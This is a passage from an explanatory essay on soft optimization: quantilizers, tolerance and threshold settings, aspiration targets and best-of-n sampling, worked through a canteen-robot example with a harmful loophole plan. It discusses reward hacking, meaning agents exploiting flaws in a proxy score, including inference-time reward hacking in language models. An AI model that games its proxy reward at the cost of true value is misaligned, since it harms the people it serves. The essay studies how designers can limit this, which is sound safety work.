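| Imitator | 59.4 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| Target of 90, always C | 88 | 88 | 88 |

Of the three cautious rules in the middle of the table, q = 0.1 is best until E's share reaches about 0.14%, q = 0.4 is best from there to about 0.88%, and imitation is best above that. Shares this small are hard to measure. To be 95% sure that E's share is below 0.14%, the designer would need records of about 2,100 evenings without a single case of E.

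### What the designer has to know

A designer who knew W for every plan would tell the robot to choose C. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, which describes a project from a 2023 AI safety research camp, makes the general point that if an agent's beliefs about the true value of its options are well calibrated, maximizing expected value by those beliefs is the best it can do. But an agent has to estimate those beliefs, and maximizing an estimate is again maximizing a proxy. The rules below are for designers who don't trust their estimates enough to maximize them, but each rule requires the designer to know something else.

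| Setting | What it bounds | What it leaves open | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ε | The loss of U compared with the best plan | Which acceptable plan the agent chooses, and so W | The scale of V* |
| Threshold M | U from below, if some plan reaches M | The same, and what to do if no plan reaches M | Whether M is feasible |
| Fraction q | How much likelier than in the base distribution any plan can become, and so the average hidden cost | How good the plans are, and whether one bad draw is survivable | The base distribution and its average hidden cost |
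| Target | The average U, from above and below | Which mixture of plans produces that average | A model with the right probabilities, and criteria for what is safe |

### Setting ε and M

A designer who sets ε for a flawed proxy needs to know the scale of V* and also faces the risk that the flaw itself determines the optimum. Suppose E scored 120 instead of 100. A tolerance of 10 would then accept only E, because every honest plan would score more than 10 below it. A threshold of M = 90 would still accept C, D and E, and a quantilizer would make the same choices as before, since E was already at the top of the ranking.

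This seems like a good reason to prefer M to ε when the score may contain loopholes. The designer can base M on what the canteen needs or on what the staff have achieved by methods the owner approves of.

M has to be feasible. Shinriki and colleagues use observations to adjust an unreachable level, which suits a learner whose score is correct. If the robot in this example kept its level just above the best average it had seen, one evening with plan E would raise the level above 100, and the robot would then favour E.

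The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* draws at random from states that score at least M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the share of corrupt states is at most x, the best threshold is M = 1 − √x. The less the designer trusts the score, the lower the threshold should be, because a lower threshold lets in more uncorrupted states and so makes the agent less likely to draw a corrupt one. If up to 1% of states may be corrupt, M is 0.9 and the agent may lose up to 0.19 per step. If up to 10% may be, M is about 0.68 and the guarantee weakens to a loss of up to 0.53 per step. Both guarantees hold provided that a share of at least √x of the states reaches M.

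### Setting q

One way to choose q is to decide how much hidden cost is tolerable. The hidden cost of a plan is U − W, which is 2 for C, 35 for D and 1,100 for E. Its average in the base distribution is

k = 0.09 × 2 + 0.009 × 35 + 0.001 × 1,100 = 1.595

If the designer can accept an average hidden cost of 16, q should be about 1.595/16, or 0.1. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argues that this is a poor way to set q, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much.

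The designer can avoid the second problem by using the guarantee that Carey analyses for scores that never understate W, and picking the q that makes the guaranteed minimum, average U minus k/q, as high as possible. For q = 0.1 the minimum is 90.55 − 15.95 = 74.6, which is also what the robot gets, since all the hidden cost lies in the plans it keeps. Repeating the calculation for other values of k gives:

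- k between about 0.06 and 2.1: the best q is 0.1.
- k between about 2.1 and 10.1: the best q is 0.4.
- k above about 10.1: the robot should imitate the staff.

A rough estimate of k may therefore be enough. But most of k comes from E, and an audit can easily miss a rare plan. If E's true share is 1%, an audit of 100 evenings has a 37% chance of missing E. A designer who missed it would estimate k at about 0.5, set q at about 0.11, and get an average W of −14.

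*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes deriving the limit from a measured error instead. The designer first trains a model to predict how valuable each plan is and how uncertain each prediction is. Testing the model on plans it hasn't seen gives an upper limit on its average error for ordinary plans. For a quantilizer, the average error is at most 1/q times that limit. The agent then looks for the way of choosing plans that does best under the worst value function consistent with the limit.

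If the limit is on the average distance between the proxy and the true value, the answer is always a quantilizer. With the post's measure of error, which also accounts for the model's uncertainty, the answer sometimes leaves out the very top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy. Leaving out E would help the robot a great deal. If it drew only from C and D, in proportion to their base shares, W would average (7.92 + 0.54)/0.099 = 85.5.

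A provable limit may be much looser than the truth. The post cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its actual error rate was about 1.8%. If the canteen designer's limit on k were also nine times too high, it would be about 14, and the designer would choose plain imitation based on the calculation above. The robot would be safe, but W would average 58.5 instead of 74.6.

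Language model developers face the same choice when they set n in best-of-n sampling. HedgeTune, the procedure from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use, because calibration happens only once. HedgeTune then solves for the n beyond which the average true score stops rising.

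If the canteen robot used best-of-n sampling on the staff's plans, average W would peak at 69.5 with n = 7 and fall to −31 with n = 100.

HedgeTune relies on there being a single peak. There is only one here, because W rises with U up to C and then falls. If W fell, recovered and fell again, there could be two peaks. The AISC report combines several sources of error to construct a case like this, in which expected value rises and falls more than once as the proxy score increases.

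*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n is open to reward hacking even when n is well chosen, and proposes a version that penalizes answers the original model would rarely give. Drawing more samples doesn't make this version worse, so the developer no longer has to tune n carefully but still has to set the strength of the penalty.

### Setting a target

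A designer who sets a target of 90 also has to exclude the mixture of A and E. One way is to limit the spread as well as the average. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction*, from the SatisfIA project, gives the example of a spacecraft that should, on average, be at a certain point in a week's time, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km.

For the robot, the scores in the bad mixture have a standard deviation of 20, so a limit of 10 would exclude it. But that limit would still let the robot choose E a third of the time, if it balanced E with B and C. A limit of 1 would allow E on only one evening in 300. Limits on U can only partly restrict E, because E's score is just 10 points away from C's.

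The other option is to use safety criteria that look at something besides U. Dima and colleagues suggest adding up an agent's scores on several such criteria, each with its own weight, and making an action's probability proportional to

e^(−β × total risk score)

The designer has to choose the criteria, their weights and β. Suppose the robot chooses between C, with a risk score of 1, and the mixture of A and E, with a score of 5. With β = 1 it picks C 98.2% of the time, and W averages 72. With β = 2 it picks C more than 99.9% of the time, and W averages 87.7. A high β works well here because the criteria rank the options correctly. It would be less safe if the criteria missed something important, because it comes close to the strict minimization the SatisfIA team warns against.

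### What a less capable agent costs

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* acknowledges that choosing at random makes an agent less useful. If E were harmless and truly worth 100, the maximizer would get 100 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would get only 85.6, a loss of 14.4 points every evening. If E is as harmful as in the original example, the quantilizer does better by 1,074.6 points. On these numbers, the quantilizer is the better choice if the designer thinks there is more than a 1.3% chance that E is that harmful.

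A company may do this calculation differently from the people it affects. If it would bear only a hundredth of the damage, so that it loses 10 points from E instead of 1,000, it gains from the quantilizer only if the chance of harm is above 13%. If the company were liable for the full damage, its calculation would match everyone else's.

Competition adds pressure to loosen the setting once the agent is in use. Customers who compare products by U will see 100 for the maximizer and about 90 for the quantilizer. A reader of the post observes that developers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly more, since each step does little extra damage and they may not notice that they have gone too far until afterwards.

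In the canteen, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average score from 90.55 to 91.1 and lowers the average W from 74.6 to 61.2. A trial of 20 evenings at the new setting has a 67% chance of producing no case of E, so the developer could easily conclude that the change was an improvement. In response, the post suggests that people may be less inclined to alter a q that follows from a measured error than one picked by hand, but it acknowledges that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit.

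SatisfIA's working assumptions also require programmers to write the core decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This has the drawback of excluding agents that consist of a single neural network trained end to end. A company that already sells such a network could limit how it selects among the network's answers, as best-of-n and its variants do, but it would have to build a different kind of system to adopt SatisfIA's approach in full.
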